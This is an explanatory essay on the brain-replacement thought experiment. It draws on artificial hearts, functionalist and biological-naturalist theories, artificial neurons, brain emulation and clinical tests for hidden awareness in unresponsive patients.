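# Replacing the brain with an artificial one: would the patient wake up, and in what mental condition?

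## Why replacing the brain differs from replacing any other part

Brain replacement is a thought experiment in the philosophy of mind. In the standard case, called single-operation replacement, surgeons anaesthetise a patient, remove the whole brain, connect an artificial brain to the same nerves and start it. An "artificial brain" here means any device that takes the living brain's place, whatever its material. Some philosophers prefer gradual replacement, in which surgeons exchange the brain's parts a few at a time while the system keeps working. Nobody can perform either operation, but philosophers discuss them because they give a concrete form to a disagreement about whether a mind needs living tissue. One side expects the patient to wake, while the other expects, at best, a body that moves and talks without experiencing anything.

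### From the leg to the brain

Replacing the brain would be the last in a series of replacements, and doctors already perform the early ones. Nobody doubts that a patient with an artificial leg is still conscious and still the same person, even when the patient's nervous system controls the leg. Surgeons working with a group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology reconnected pairs of muscles in the stumps of seven amputees, so that the muscles kept signalling the limb's position to the brain. The patients then walked on a powered leg controlled by their own nervous systems. MIT News' *A prosthesis driven by the nervous system helps people with amputation walk* reports that they climbed stairs and got round obstacles more naturally than seven people with conventional amputations, with less than a fifth of the normal sensory feedback.

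In December 1982 Barney Clark, a retired dentist of 61, received the first permanent artificial heart in Salt Lake City, an aluminium and polyurethane pump driven by a 400-pound air compressor. Some members of the public asked whether a man with a mechanical heart could still love. Webb, in *Utah and the Artificial Heart*, quotes the reply of Willem Kolff, who had started the University of Utah's artificial organs department. Kolff said that emotions, as far as he knew, take place in the brain, and that palpitations were secondary and a patient who missed them could turn up the pump. Clark himself told his wife before the operation that he wondered if he would love her differently afterwards, according to Deseret News' *Family, doctors pay tribute to Barney Clark* (1992).

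Accounts of Clark's waking differ in detail, but in all of them he knew his wife. In University of Utah Health's *The First Artificial Heart, 30 Years Later* (2012), the surgeon William DeVries recalled that Clark reported no pain, turned to his wife and told her "even though I have no heart, I still love you". Deseret News reported that he could not speak and mouthed "I love you". Time reported in 1982 that he recognised his wife's face and voice and signalled that he was not in pain. The line about having no heart may have been embellished in later retellings.

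Kolff could be so confident because physiologists had found out which organ matters. Aristotle instead made the heart the centre of sensation and movement, against the Hippocratic doctors of his day, as *Aristotle on the Brain* (Gross, 1995) recounts. He thought the brain's main work was to cool the heat that the heart produced. *Aristotle on the Anatomy of the Brain* (Clarke and Stannard, 1963) adds that he denied the brain any part in sensation. A surgeon of Aristotle's school would have seen Clark's operation as a modern reader sees the standard case, with a machine replacing the organ that feels and everyone waiting to see whether the patient opens his eyes.

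Clark's later history fits Kolff's view. A week after the operation he had a series of seizures, which his doctors attributed to an imbalance of fluids and salts. He was often disoriented from then on, and according to a later article in Time, he sometimes believed he was still a dentist in Seattle. His mental condition did change, but this followed a disturbance of the brain, not the loss of the heart. On his 112th day with the device he fell unconscious while the pump kept running, and the doctors had to decide to turn it off.

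Artificial hearts have since kept people alive for years. Picard Medical (2026), the parent company of one manufacturer, reports more than 2,100 implants of its device and describes a patient who lived on it for 1,636 days before a transplant. Monash University's *Australia’s first durable total artificial heart implant announced as a success* reports that a man in Australia went home from hospital with a newer model in early 2025. Like Clark's case, these cases provide no evidence about minds in machines, because the artificial heart only supplied blood and the patients woke with their own living brains.

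A cochlear implant brings the machinery closer to the brain. It picks up sound with a microphone, turns it into electrical impulses and sends them to the auditory nerve, bypassing the damaged part of the ear. About a million people had received one by 2021–2022, according to an estimate in *Equitable access to cochlear implants*. But the brain still has to recognise the signal as sound, as NIDCD, the US institute for research on deafness, explains. Machinery could replace far more of the body and the brain would still do this work. In *Animalism and Brains*, Alexander Pruss imagines machinery that pumps blood through a patient's head after surgeons have disconnected the whole body below the neck. He thinks the patient could survive this and even watch it happen.

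Each earlier replacement succeeded because a living brain received what the new part delivered, got used to it and told the doctors how it felt. In the standard case, no living brain remains to do this. The patient's testimony also has a different standing as evidence, because it comes from the device under test, whereas Clark's indication that he had no pain came from a brain that doctors had not altered.

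In *Can Machines Be Conscious?*, Sunday Grève and Yu question whether replacing the brain is so different from replacing a limb. They start from prosthetic limbs that exchange signals with the brain in both directions. They suppose that nervous activity underpins everything in the mind, that the nervous system extends into the limbs and brings limb sensations into ordinary experience, and that some amputees have such sensations through an artificial limb. If so, they argue, the artificial limb is already part of what constitutes the amputee's consciousness. They concede that this does not show that a machine can be conscious, since some human part may be indispensable. But they doubt that the boundary between brain and limb matters much, because both contain nerve activity, and they go on to imagine a woman whose whole nervous system surgeons replace over many years.

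The argument is weakest where it moves from supplying information to an experience to being part of it. Many amputees feel a phantom limb, which suggests that the nerves of a leg supply information to the experience and that the brain can have the experience without them. If so, an artificial leg replaces a source of information rather than part of the experience. Sunday Grève and Yu are right that nerve cells are nerve cells wherever they are, and that anyone who thinks the brain is special must explain what is special about it, but the prosthetic leg does not show that there is no such explanation.

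### Where the idea came from

The physicist J. D. Bernal described most of the series in *The World, the Flesh & the Devil* (1929), half a century before Clark's operation. He imagines an eminent physiologist who breaks his neck and must choose between giving up his body and giving up his life. The physiologist chooses to live, for "it is brain that counts". His brain sits in fluid inside a short rigid cylinder, where an artificial heart, lung and gut supply it with fresh blood. The eyes look into an optical box connected to telescopes and microscopes, and the motor nerves work a set of limbs rather like a crustacean's. Bernal thought this within reach, since experimenters had already kept a dog's brain alive in a similar way. These replacements are of the same kind as Clark's heart, because the physiologist keeps the brain he was born with. Bernal expected that brain to last three hundred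 years, perhaps a thousand, before its cells wore out.

Bernal gets past that limit in half a sentence near the end of the chapter. By then, the people he imagines have joined their brains into compound minds, and manufactured living material has taken over what he calls the brain's inferior functions, in which he includes memory. The brain itself has spread out into separate groups of cells that can be repaired and exchanged. Bernal writes that this gives it a practically eternal existence, because even replacing an organic brain cell with a "synthetic apparatus" would not break the continuity of consciousness.

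He gives no reason, and his half-sentence rests on three assumptions that were later debated. The first is that the synthetic cell would contribute to consciousness whatever the living one had contributed. The second is that what holds for one cell holds for all of them, since a brain in which only a few cells could be replaced would not last for ever. The third is that whoever is conscious at the end of the process is the person who began it. He did, however, offer his picture of the future as a fable.

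Alan Turing considered the idea as a way of building a machine, not of saving a patient. His 1948 report *Intelligent Machinery* was unpublished in his lifetime, according to *The Alan Turing Internet Scrapbook*. In it, he suggested that one way to make a thinking machine would be to take a man as a whole and replace all his parts with machinery: cameras for the eyes, microphones for the ears, wheels and motors for the limbs, and some sort of electronic brain. He thought the method would probably work but set it aside as far too slow and cumbersome.

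Turing did offer some support. He pointed out that engineers can imitate any small part of a man, and that electronic circuits seem to have the essential properties of nerves because they carry information from place to place and store it. Calling these properties essential assumes that nerves contribute nothing else to experience. If they do, the circuits may lack it, and a man rebuilt from them may lack it entirely. Turing was interested in whether the result would think, and he proposed to judge that by performance, for example by whether a chess player could tell a program from a human opponent. Two years later he allowed that a machine might be made to enjoy strawberries and cream, from which Sunday Grève and Yu infer that he thought machines could also be conscious.

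### Three questions in one operation

When Clark looked at his wife, it was clear at once that someone was awake, that this person was free of pain and able to recognise a face, and that he was Barney Clark. Nobody had to distinguish these three questions, because with a living brain they are answered together. After a brain replacement, they might have to be answered separately.

Whether anyone wakes is a question about phenomenal consciousness, which means having experience. If a subject has it, there is something it is like to be that subject. A patient who comes round with a dry mouth and a headache is phenomenally conscious, but presumably was not an hour earlier under deep anaesthetic. Having experience is different from behaving as conscious people do. Speaks (2018), in *Fading qualia and dancing qualia*, notes that a robot might perform many human functions, and we could still ask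 whether there is something it is like to be that robot. Likewise, in the standard case, the eyes may open and the mouth may ask for water, but these movements don't establish that anyone is thirsty.

Even if someone is conscious after the replacement, what the experience is like remains open. Philosophers call the felt qualities of experience, such as how red looks or how pain feels, qualia. Cochlear implants show that these qualities can change without raising doubt about whether the recipient is conscious or who the recipient is. Hearing through an implant differs from normal hearing and takes time to learn, according to NIDCD. Chalmers (1995), in *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia*, likewise distinguishes two possible failures. A system might do everything that a conscious person does and have no experience at all. Or it might have different experiences, seeing red things as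 that person sees blue ones while sorting colours exactly as that person does.

The third matter is personal identity, or whether the person who wakes is the patient. *Would You Survive Brain Twinning?*, a post on the Oxford Uehiro Centre's blog, assumes that an artificial device can support conscious activity just as a human brain can. In its example, a patient, C, moves his consciousness to such a device and his body is buried. The post then asks whether C has survived, which waking alone doesn't settle. The patient's beliefs don't settle it either. After his seizures, Clark was wrong about his own circumstances but was still Clark, and someone who wakes with an artificial brain might be mistaken about being the patient despite feeling sure of it and having all the patient's memories.

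### What a brain might contribute

Most of the disagreement about whether the patient would wake up is about which features of a brain make waking possible. One candidate is the substrate, the material in which a process is carried out. Another is the functional organisation, the pattern of causal dependence among parts, inputs and outputs, described without saying what the parts are made of. A game of chess keeps the same organisation, move for move, whether its substrate is a wooden board or a screen. Chalmers specifies a functional organisation by listing its components, the states each can be in, and the rules by which each state depends on earlier states and on inputs. For example, a stair light with a switch on each of two floors has two switches and a lamp, each with two possible states, and the rule that the lamp is lit exactly when the switches are in different positions. An electrician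 could build this organisation with copper wire, and a plumber could build it with valves and a jet of water in place of the lamp.

Functionalism is a family of views that mental states depend on how a system is functionally organised, not on what it is made of. For a functionalist, pain is whatever state results from bodily damage and, together with the person's other states, leads to wincing, complaint and a wish for it to stop. On this view, neurons fill that role in us, and chips could fill it too. We already classify hearts by function. Clark's polyurethane device counted as a heart because it pumped blood. A functionalist therefore expects the patient in the standard case to wake if the device has the right organisation.

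Biological naturalism, which the philosopher John Searle developed, holds that consciousness depends on specific biological properties or causal powers of living brains. An essay in The New York Review of Books summarizes his position as the view that consciousness consists of inner, subjective states, such as feelings of pain, and is also a biological process, a feature of the organic brain. A plastic heart pumps blood, but even an exact computer model of a heart does not, and the biological naturalist suspects that an artificial brain may likewise fail to produce consciousness. Searle (1990), in *Is the Brain's Mind a Computer Program?*, calls human beings machines of a special biological kind and says that, for all anyone knows, another thinking machine might be built from silicon chips or vacuum tubes. But he denies that the right program or pattern guarantees thought.

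### Imaginable and possible

Arguments about the standard case often begin from what people can imagine. We can easily imagine the patient's body sitting up and chatting to the nurses without being conscious, and about as easily imagine the patient waking as if from an ordinary operation. How much either scenario shows depends on the kind of possibility at issue. Something is logically possible if its description contains no contradiction. It is naturally, or nomologically, possible only if our laws of nature also allow it. A stone that rises when someone lets go of it is logically possible but not naturally possible.

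Chalmers grants that we can coherently imagine a system with the same fine-grained functional organisation as a conscious person but no experience. That may be enough to refute a strong functionalism on which experience simply is a functional property. But it isn't evidence about what would happen to a real patient, just as being able to imagine a world without relativity isn't evidence against Einstein's theory. Under the principle of organisational invariance, which Chalmers defends, a system that matches a conscious one in organisation and current state has the same experiences in any world with our laws of nature. One can therefore believe that experience is something over and above the physical process and still expect the patient to wake, because a law connects the two. Nearly all the later arguments for and against waking are about natural possibility, meaning what our laws of nature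 allow.

Those laws affect whether the surgery is possible, as well as its outcome. Mogensen's *How to Resist the Fading Qualia Argument* points out that Chalmers's principle of organisational invariance could be true even if every possible conscious system had to be made of neurons, glia (the brain's other main cells) and the like. The laws of nature may sharply limit which materials can realise the organisation that consciousness requires. If they do, the principle could hold and there would still be no device to implant.

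## What an artificial brain would have to reproduce

An engineer building the device for the standard case would need a more precise specification than "it should work like the brain." A pendulum clock and a digital clock are alike in that both tell the time, but their mechanisms are quite different. Philosophers who expect the patient to wake have to say which kind of likeness they mean, and their answer affects whether anybody could build the device.

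### Parts, states and rules

A functional organisation, like that of the stair light, consists of parts, the states each part can be in, and rules. Chalmers (2012), in *A Computational Foundation for the Study of Cognition*, a paper he had written in 1993, gives this a mathematical form. The state of the whole system is a list, s₁ to sₙ, with one entry for each part. Each part has its own rule, which gives its next state from the present states of all the parts and from the input x:

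sᵢ(t + 1) = fᵢ(s₁(t), s₂(t), …, sₙ(t), x(t))

Similar rules determine the outputs. For a brain, the list might have one entry per neuron, and the rule for each neuron would mostly involve the few thousand others that connect to it.

To have this organisation, a physical system must also have a separate region for each part on the list, and the rules must hold for every combination of states, including those that never occur. If the rules had to hold only for the combinations that do occur, almost anything would qualify. In *Jaron's World*, Lanier imagines recording the paths of all the hailstones in a storm and searching through every possible computer design for one that interprets the storm, moment by moment, as the activity of a brain program. He asks whether the hailstorm is then conscious. By the standard set in Chalmers's *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?* (1996),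 the storm doesn't even have the brain's organisation. If one hailstone had been somewhere else, the others would not have changed course in the way the rules require. A videotape of someone's life fails for the same reason, since it shows the right sequence of events but could not have responded to a different one.

Two systems are functional isomorphs if the same description of parts, states and rules fits both in enough detail, and if their corresponding parts are in corresponding states at the time in question.

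### A network of three units

A simple network has three units, A, B and C, which are each on or off and all update at the same time. After each update, A is on if B or C was on before it, B is on if A and C were both on, and C is on if A was on and B was off. A unit is off if its condition isn't met. The network has 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 possible states, and the rules determine which state follows each one.

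| On now | On next |
|---|---|
| none | none |
| A | C |
| B | A |
| C | A |
| A and B | A |
| A and C | A, B and C |
| B and C | A |
| A, B and C | A and B |

A biologist could build this network from nerve cells, with "on" meaning that a cell has just fired. B and C each excite A strongly enough to fire it alone. A and C each excite B weakly, so B fires only when both have fired. A excites C, and B inhibits it. An electrician could build the same network from relays, which are switches operated by current in a coil. Current reaches A's coil through contacts on B and C wired side by side, so either contact can complete the circuit. It reaches B's coil through contacts on A and C wired one after the other, so both must close. It reaches C's coil through a contact on A and then a contact on B that opens when B comes on. A timer makes the relays switch together. If either network starts with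 only A and C on, all three units come on next, then only A and B, then only A. After that, C alone and A alone alternate indefinitely.

If cells A and C are on while all the relays are off, the two systems still follow the same rules, but the cells will go on firing and the relays will never move. The requirement that their states correspond excludes this pair. Chalmers includes that requirement because otherwise his sleeping twin would count as sharing his organisation, though the twin plainly doesn't share his experiences.

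In the standard case, this means the surgeons have to wire the device correctly and also start it in the right state. This is difficult because the brain they have just removed was under anaesthetic, which reached it through the blood, as oxygen, sugar and hormones do. A device connected only to the nerves would contain no drug that could wear off. Its designers would have to simulate the drug's effects and their decline, or start the device in a state the brain would have reached some hours later.

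Grain is how finely one divides the system into parts and states. If one treats the whole three-unit network as a single part that is "active" when any unit is on and "silent" otherwise, the table reduces to one rule, that the network stays as it is. A brick lying still has the same organisation. At a much finer grain, the cells have thousands of ion channels and the relays have none, so the two networks no longer match. At a coarse enough level, Chalmers notes, a brain is just two interacting hemispheres, and nobody supposes that copying only that much would wake a patient. He chooses a grain fine enough to determine how the system would behave in any circumstances, and thinks the level of neurons is probably sufficient for a brain.

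A third device could show the same pattern of lights as the relays without sharing their organisation. It is a box with three lamps, a pointer and a printed table of eight rows. Each row lists which lamps to light and which row the pointer moves to next. The relays affect one another, so if someone holds relay B off when A and B would both have been on, C comes on next instead of A. But unscrewing lamp B in the box doesn't change how the pointer moves. The box has one part with eight states, whereas the relay network has three parts with two states each.

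The box is also impractical for anything larger. The roundworm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons, so 300 two-state units would make a crude model of its nervous system. An electrician could build that model from 300 relays, but the box's table would need one row for every possible state. That is 2³⁰⁰, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰ rows, far more than the roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms in the observable universe.

### Four devices

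Surgeons might put any of four quite different devices into the patient's head, and arguments about one often don't apply to the others.

Surgeons might replace each neuron with an artificial one, as in gradual replacement. Chalmers describes a chip with transducers that turn incoming electrical signals and ions into a digital signal. The chip computes on this signal and converts the result into electrical and chemical output. Once the surgeons have replaced two neighbouring neurons, they can replace the transducers between them with a digital connection. In the end, only the chips that connect to the body's nerves still use chemical signals.

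Or they might install a whole artificial brain at once, with a physical part for each neuron and a physical connection for each synapse. This design suits replacement in a single operation. It needs transducers only where it meets the rest of the body, because no living brain tissue remains for it to connect to.

The surgeons might instead connect the nerves to an ordinary computer running a program that emulates the brain. In Lanier's version of the story, which he credits above all to the philosopher Daniel Dennett, a wireless gadget replaces each neuron and exchanges signals with a simulated neuron on a nearby computer. Each gadget has to connect with about 7,000 synapses. Once every neuron has been replaced, the computer does all the processing, so the surgeons can discard the gadgets and let the simulated neurons signal to one another in software. Even at one neuron a second, replacing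 100 billion neurons would take more than 3,000 years.

Last, they might use anything that makes the body behave as the patient would have, such as an impossibly large version of the box with the pointer.

The artificial neurons and the whole artificial brain are isomorphs of the living brain if their parts follow the same rules. The device that matches only behaviour is not an isomorph, and functionalists have no reason to think it would wake. Chalmers himself accepts that a giant lookup table might produce any behaviour and still have no mind.

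The emulation is the disputed case, because an ordinary computer has no component that is connected to its neighbours as a neuron is. It stores a number for each simulated neuron, and a processor fetches the numbers, works out new ones and writes them back. Chalmers counts this as the same organisation as the brain's, because the stored numbers are physical states of circuits, and if the number for one neuron had been different, the numbers for the neurons it connects to would have been different too. He compares the processor to a demon who takes over the work of more and more neurons, until he alone keeps the records for the whole brain. On his view, the records still depend on one another in the same way, and the demon only passes the influence along, so any experiences would belong to the system of records.

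Chalmers's condition that each part must have its own region is hard to apply to many computers, because they use virtual memory, which stores a value wherever there is free space and moves it about. He admits that the condition may be too strict for such machines. He suggests either loosening it or saying that the computer has a more complicated organisation from which one can derive the brain's organisation mathematically, but he doesn't choose between the two.

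Harnad (2012), in *The causal topography of cognition*, replies to Chalmers that a computer can simulate the causal structure of cognition but cannot implement it. The usual comparison is with a simulated hurricane, which doesn't make anything wet. Chalmers answers that a hurricane has to include wind and water, but consciousness may depend on organisation alone. If it does, a simulation with the right organisation would be conscious. That is a fair answer to the comparison, but Chalmers's case that consciousness depends on organisation still relies on his arguments about replacing neurons.

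Integrated information theory gives a more specific reason for excluding the emulation. According to this theory, consciousness belongs to a physical system whose parts constrain one another's past and future states as a single whole, and a quantity called Φ measures how much they do so. *What we are is more than what we do* (2021), a defence of the theory, argues that a computer would probably break up into many small causal units whatever program it was running, but that a silicon brain with a causal structure very like a natural one would be conscious in the sense that we are. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) likewise reports that, on this theory, a serial computer simulating a brain's feedback and integration lacks the brain's cause-effect structure. So someone who accepts the theory can expect the patient to wake with a whole artificial brain but not with an emulation, even if both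 are made of silicon.

*Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0* (2022) supports this with an example similar to the box and the relays. It describes three small networks that go through equivalent sequences of overall states and produce the same outputs, yet one has a Φ of 21.01 in the theory's units and another has 3.64. This is probably not a counterexample to Chalmers, because the same overall state corresponds to different settings of the individual units in each network, so the networks differ when described unit by unit. The emulation is a harder case because it can match the brain unit by unit. If the programmer gives every simulated neuron a fixed place in memory, the emulation meets Chalmers's definition. Proponents of integrated information theory then dispute whether his definition captures what matters for experience, a question that a definition can't settle.

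### Whether anyone could make the parts

Everything so far assumes that something other than a neuron can follow a neuron's rules. Two philosophers of biology dispute this. They deny that anyone could make an exact functional copy, at least from the usual materials. *Do Computers Have the Wrong "Substrate" for Consciousness?* associates this view with Godfrey-Smith and distinguishes it from another kind of biological naturalism, which it associates with Searle and which holds that even an exact functional copy would lack experience.

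Cao (2022) argues in *Multiple realizability and the spirit of functionalism* that neurons are more complicated than the simple devices philosophers have pictured, which add up their inputs and either fire or don't. A chip could easily replace a neuron that did only that. Real neurons also communicate by nitric oxide, a gas that diffuses through the tissue without needing a synapse, and by transmitters that leak out and reach more distant cells. Glial cells called astrocytes regulate synapses, and in fruit flies they directly control some behaviour, including startle responses. Blood flow affects neural activity as well as responding to it. A single branch of a neuron can fire and release transmitter locally with hardly any effect on the cell body, so the unit that matters is sometimes smaller than a neuron.

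Cao argues that the same molecules and processes do several jobs at once. ATP, for example, carries energy within cells and is also a signal between them. Signalling therefore can't be separated from metabolism the way a program can be moved from one computer to another. A replacement for a single neuron would have to absorb and release the right chemicals at the right rates, and keep changing its own future responses. Ned Block, quoted in Godfrey-Smith's *Nervous Systems, Functionalism, and Artificial Minds* (2023), adds gap junctions, direct openings between neurons through which many kinds of molecule pass. Block thinks it may be difficult or impossible to simulate such mechanisms in real time in a small space.

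Cao argues that a computer may be able in principle to work out all this chemistry and send the results to the right places, but that doing so may be impossible in the time and space available. Simulating the interaction of just two proteins for less than a millisecond already takes an enormous amount of computing, and an artificial brain has to keep up with a body. The energy supply is limited too. Thagard (2022), in *Energy requirements undermine substrate independence and mind-body functionalism*, argues that trade-offs between energy and information are unavoidable and are left out of discussions of substrate independence. Limits on size and heat matter less for the thought experiment than for a real implant, because a surgeon could put the machine in the next room and run cables to the patient. The limit on speed matters more, since a patient whose brain ran a thousand times too slowly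 could not hold a conversation or even stand up.

Godfrey-Smith (2016), in *Mind, Matter, and Metabolism*, argues that silicon parts won't do the same things as cells, except at a coarse grain, though he doesn't conclude that silicon is the wrong material for experience. Cells work at a scale of a few millionths of a millimetre, in water, where large molecules vibrate and rearrange themselves without outside power and water molecules strike each of them trillions of times a second. A cell functions by biasing this motion in useful directions. Since similarity of function comes in degrees, he rejects the idea of a perfect functional duplicate in a different material. In the replacement, a process may take a millisecond longer, or two processes may be slightly less well synchronised. As surgeons replaced more cells, these differences would accumulate in the patient's behaviour as well as inside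 the head.

Chalmers makes a good case that small differences need not matter, because brains are noisy and a neuron given the same input twice will respond a little differently each time. In his view, a substitute only has to respond in some way that the original might have if the noise had been different. Godfrey-Smith answers that neurons also change with use, so the rules governing their responses keep shifting under the influence of other biological processes. A substitute could stay within the range of noise on every occasion and still drift away from the original over months. This is a reasonable worry about the patient's later life, but it is much less clear that it bears on the first hour after the operation, when we would find out whether anyone had woken.

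Electrical activity that spreads across many cells creates a different problem, because it doesn't belong to any one part. Neurons affect their neighbours through the electric fields they produce, an effect called ephaptic coupling. A post entitled *It's time to say goodbye to "functionally equivalent artificial neurons"* argues that anyone who leaves such effects out of a model has to show that they don't matter. Godfrey-Smith thinks that large-scale rhythms do matter, and cites experiments in which fruit flies saw a large and a small object flickering at different rates. The flies usually attended to the large one, and their brain activity followed its flicker. When the experimenters switched on a reward circuit in their brains to make the small object more attractive, the flies attended to it more often, and a faster rhythm of the brain's own, at 20 to 30 cycles a second, synchronised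 with its flicker. This suggests that the rhythm is related to attention, but it doesn't show that the rhythm causes attention, or that a network of chips with the right connections would fail to produce a similar one.

The difficulties are worst for a chip among living cells, because it has to handle all their chemistry. Mogensen notes that replacing single neurons might therefore be impossible even if a complete silicon isomorph were possible. That would favour the standard case over gradual replacement. In a whole artificial brain, one part could signal a change in nitric oxide to another by sending a number, without any gas having to diffuse. Whether that counts as the same organisation depends on whether the gas matters only for its effects on other parts, as a functionalist will say it does.

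### What Chalmers's reply gives up

Chalmers replies to the claim that no chip could do a neuron's job by saying that his principle is conditional. It applies only to functional isomorphs, systems with the same functional organisation, so it would hold even if none could be made from silicon. Cao accepts this and questions only whether different materials can have that organisation.

But the principle then does not cover the standard case, because whatever the surgeons installed would not be an isomorph. The choice of grain makes this worse. Many devices qualify as isomorphs if the grain is coarse, but it is doubtful that they share the patient's experience. A fine grain makes the principle very hard to deny, but then hardly anything except living brain tissue qualifies. At the extreme, the principle implies only that a brain exactly like the patient's would have the same experiences, which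 neither side disputes.

Anyone who expects the patient to wake therefore needs the stronger claim that a close enough approximation would also be conscious. This claim has some support. People stay conscious while they lose neurons, run a fever or drink three glasses of wine, all of which alter the brain's fine-grained organisation by far more than timing differences of a millisecond would. Consciousness evidently doesn't depend on every detail. But these are all changes to living brains, so they don't show whether the details a chip would leave out are dispensable. Godfrey-Smith concedes that his argument about grain doesn't rule out reproducing everything that matters much in a physically different system. He guesses that an artificial brain could be conscious if it had real large-scale electrical dynamics like a brain's, which present computers lack.

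*Substrate Flexibility and the Copernican Principle of Consciousness* argues that the universe probably contains at least a thousand behaviourally sophisticated species, that their substrates differ substantially, and that it would be strange if only those built like us were conscious. If this is right, consciousness is less likely to require our particular chemistry, but it doesn't follow that anyone could copy a given human brain into another material. A conscious alien could have an organisation suited to its own chemistry, while an artificial brain would need one that fits the patient.

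### What engineers have built

Engineers have made artificial neurons that reproduce some of what neurons do. In December 2019, a team at the University of Bath reported silicon circuits that accurately mimicked the electrical properties of rat neurons, including cells involved in breathing, according to Yeager in *Artificial Neurons Fire in Life-Like Patterns*. The chip is a quarter the size of a postage stamp, according to Santora (2020) in *Artificial neurons may repair damaged cells and circuits*. Another team had made an artificial neuron from a conductive organic chemical in 2015, but it was too big to implant in a human brain. The Bath circuits match the electrical properties of neurons, which Cao considers too narrow a standard.

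*Talking to biological neurons like a "native" speaker by an artificial neuron* describes a device that communicates with cells chemically. A carbon-based sensor detects dopamine, a memristor (a component whose resistance depends on its past activity) processes the signal, and a heat-sensitive gel releases dopamine in response. The device exchanged dopamine with living rat cells, and it could trigger movements of a mouse's leg. It is a real example of the transducer that Chalmers imagined, but it handles only one transmitter, and the rat cells came from an adrenal gland tumour. It hasn't yet taken a neuron's place in a working brain.

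In 2025, a team at the University of Southern California reported much smaller artificial neurons, each taking up the space of a single transistor, according to USC Viterbi's *Artificial neurons developed by USC team replicate biological function*. The team next plans to integrate large numbers of them. It wants to build computers that use less energy, so the result is more relevant to building a whole artificial brain, where size and power are the obstacles, than to making artificial neurons work with living ones.

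The hippocampal memory prosthesis comes nearest to replacing part of a human brain's function. The hippocampus helps to form new memories, and signals pass through it from a region called CA3 to another called CA1. Researchers at the University of Southern California and Wake Forest recorded from both regions in epilepsy patients who already had electrodes there for medical reasons. They fitted a mathematical model that predicts CA1's firing from CA3's, then stimulated CA1 with the firing pattern the model predicted for a successful memory. In 2018 they reported that the patients' recall improved by about 35 per cent. The model was useful even though it is very coarse, treating a whole stretch of tissue as a single rule from inputs to outputs. But the patients kept their own hippocampus, and the rest of their living brain could interpret the stimulation.

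Attempts at brain emulation have concentrated on small animals. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) covers the roundworm, larval zebrafish, fruit fly and mouse, and divides the work into recording a brain's activity, reconstructing its structure and building the model. These tasks fit Chalmers's definition fairly well. A wiring diagram shows the parts and which depend on which, while recordings are needed to find the states and the rules. Biologists published the roundworm's wiring diagram in 1986, but it left out too much for them to emulate the worm from the diagram alone.

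Simulating the fruit fly has gone better. In 2024 researchers finished mapping an adult fly's brain, which has about 140,000 neurons and 50 million synapses. Philip Shiu, one of Zanichelli's co-authors, led a team that turned the map into a simulation in which every neuron just adds up its inputs and fires at a threshold. When the team activated the simulated neurons that detect sugar, the model correctly predicted which neurons further along would respond and make the fly extend its mouthparts. So for some behaviour, the wiring and a very simple rule are enough, without glia, gap junctions or diffusing chemicals. But feeding is a short, reflex-like task, and Cao, who has doubts about copying the brain as a whole, is optimistic about copying such narrow capacities.

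In November 2025 the Allen Institute in Seattle and its Japanese partners announced a simulation of an entire mouse cortex, with nearly ten million neurons and 26 billion synapses, run on the supercomputer Fugaku. They built it from data on many mice, so there is no individual mouse whose brain states it could match.

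## What waking up means and in what condition the patient might wake

If engineers overcome these obstacles and a nurse says that the patient is awake, she might mean that his eyes are open, that he squeezed her hand when asked, that he wanted to know what day it was, or that he is having experiences again. After an ordinary operation nobody needs to distinguish these meanings, because a patient who shows one of the signs usually shows the others soon afterwards. But with brain injury or anaesthesia, a patient can have some of these abilities without the others, and the same might be true with an artificial brain.

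### Four senses of waking

Doctors call the most basic sense of waking up "arousal". An aroused patient opens his eyes, yawns and cycles between sleep and wakefulness. A responsive patient also acts appropriately when someone speaks or moves, for example by squeezing a hand on request. Philosophers often use the term "access consciousness" for a patient's ability to use information in thought and speech, as when he sees that it is dark outside, remembers that his wife was due at six and asks where she is. Phenomenal consciousness would include how the dark window looks to him and how his worry feels.

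Arousal alone would be poor evidence that the operation had worked, since a timer and two small motors could open a patient's eyelids every morning. Squeezing a hand on request is better evidence, though a voice-controlled gripper could do that too. Most of the disagreement about the standard case is over whether a device that uses information would also have experience. A functionalist expects a device with the right organisation to do both, while a biological naturalist thinks it might only use information.

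### Patients who seem unaware

Some people who survive a severe brain injury open their eyes, sleep and wake, but show no awareness of anything around them. *Can she hear me?* (Hawkins, 2026) explains that doctors used to call this the vegetative state, and that many now prefer "unresponsive wakefulness syndrome". These patients may also grimace or cry, which many doctors regard as reflexes. In 1994 a task force of medical societies stated that people who remain in this state cannot be conscious of pain.

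Twelve years later, Adrian Owen and his colleagues tested a 23-year-old woman who was still in a vegetative state five months after a severe head injury. At the bedside, she had given no sign that she understood anything. They scanned her brain with functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks blood flow, and asked her to imagine playing tennis and then walking through her home. The review *Recovery of consciousness after acute brain injury* reports that blood flow rose in different regions for the two tasks, much as it did in healthy volunteers.

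Some patients who do not visibly follow commands can follow them mentally, which neurologists call cognitive motor dissociation. *Cognitive Motor Dissociation in Disorders of Consciousness* (Bodien, Allanson and colleagues, 2024) looked for it in 353 adults with brain injuries at six centres. Examiners tested each patient at the bedside with a standard scale. Within seven days of that test, researchers also gave the patient instructions such as "imagine opening and closing your hand" during fMRI or electroencephalography (EEG), which records the brain's electrical activity through the scalp. Of the 241 patients who had not visibly followed any command, 60 (25 per cent) followed one during fMRI or EEG.

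Hawkins applies the figure of up to one in four to patients with unresponsive wakefulness syndrome, which is a little too high. Slightly more than half of the 60 patients counted in that figure had shown some other sign of awareness at the bedside, such as following a moving object with their eyes. Bodien and colleagues' percentages imply a rate of about one in five among patients whom the bedside test had classed as comatose or vegetative.

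The tests also miss many people who are aware, so a negative result is weak evidence that the patient is unaware. Of 112 patients who could follow commands at the bedside, only 43 passed on fMRI or EEG. When the centres tried their methods on small groups of healthy volunteers, between 70 and 100 per cent passed. Hawkins describes a woman who failed a similar test and later recovered enough to tell the researchers that she had understood the task and tried to do it.

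Positive results can be wrong as well. Gorenshtein, Adiniaev and colleagues (2026), in *False-Positive Calls of Reimplemented Published Analyses for Covert Command-Following*, rebuilt ten published EEG analyses and ran them on recordings of patients who had been given no command. Three of the ten classed between 14 and 23 per cent of the patients as following commands, and the other seven classed at most 7 per cent. Running one of the three methods seven times instead of once raised the share of patients with at least one positive result from 14 to 63 per cent. Another of the three compares the strength of different frequencies in the EEG. Some of the centres in the 2024 study used a similar comparison, so a few of the 60 patients may have been false positives.

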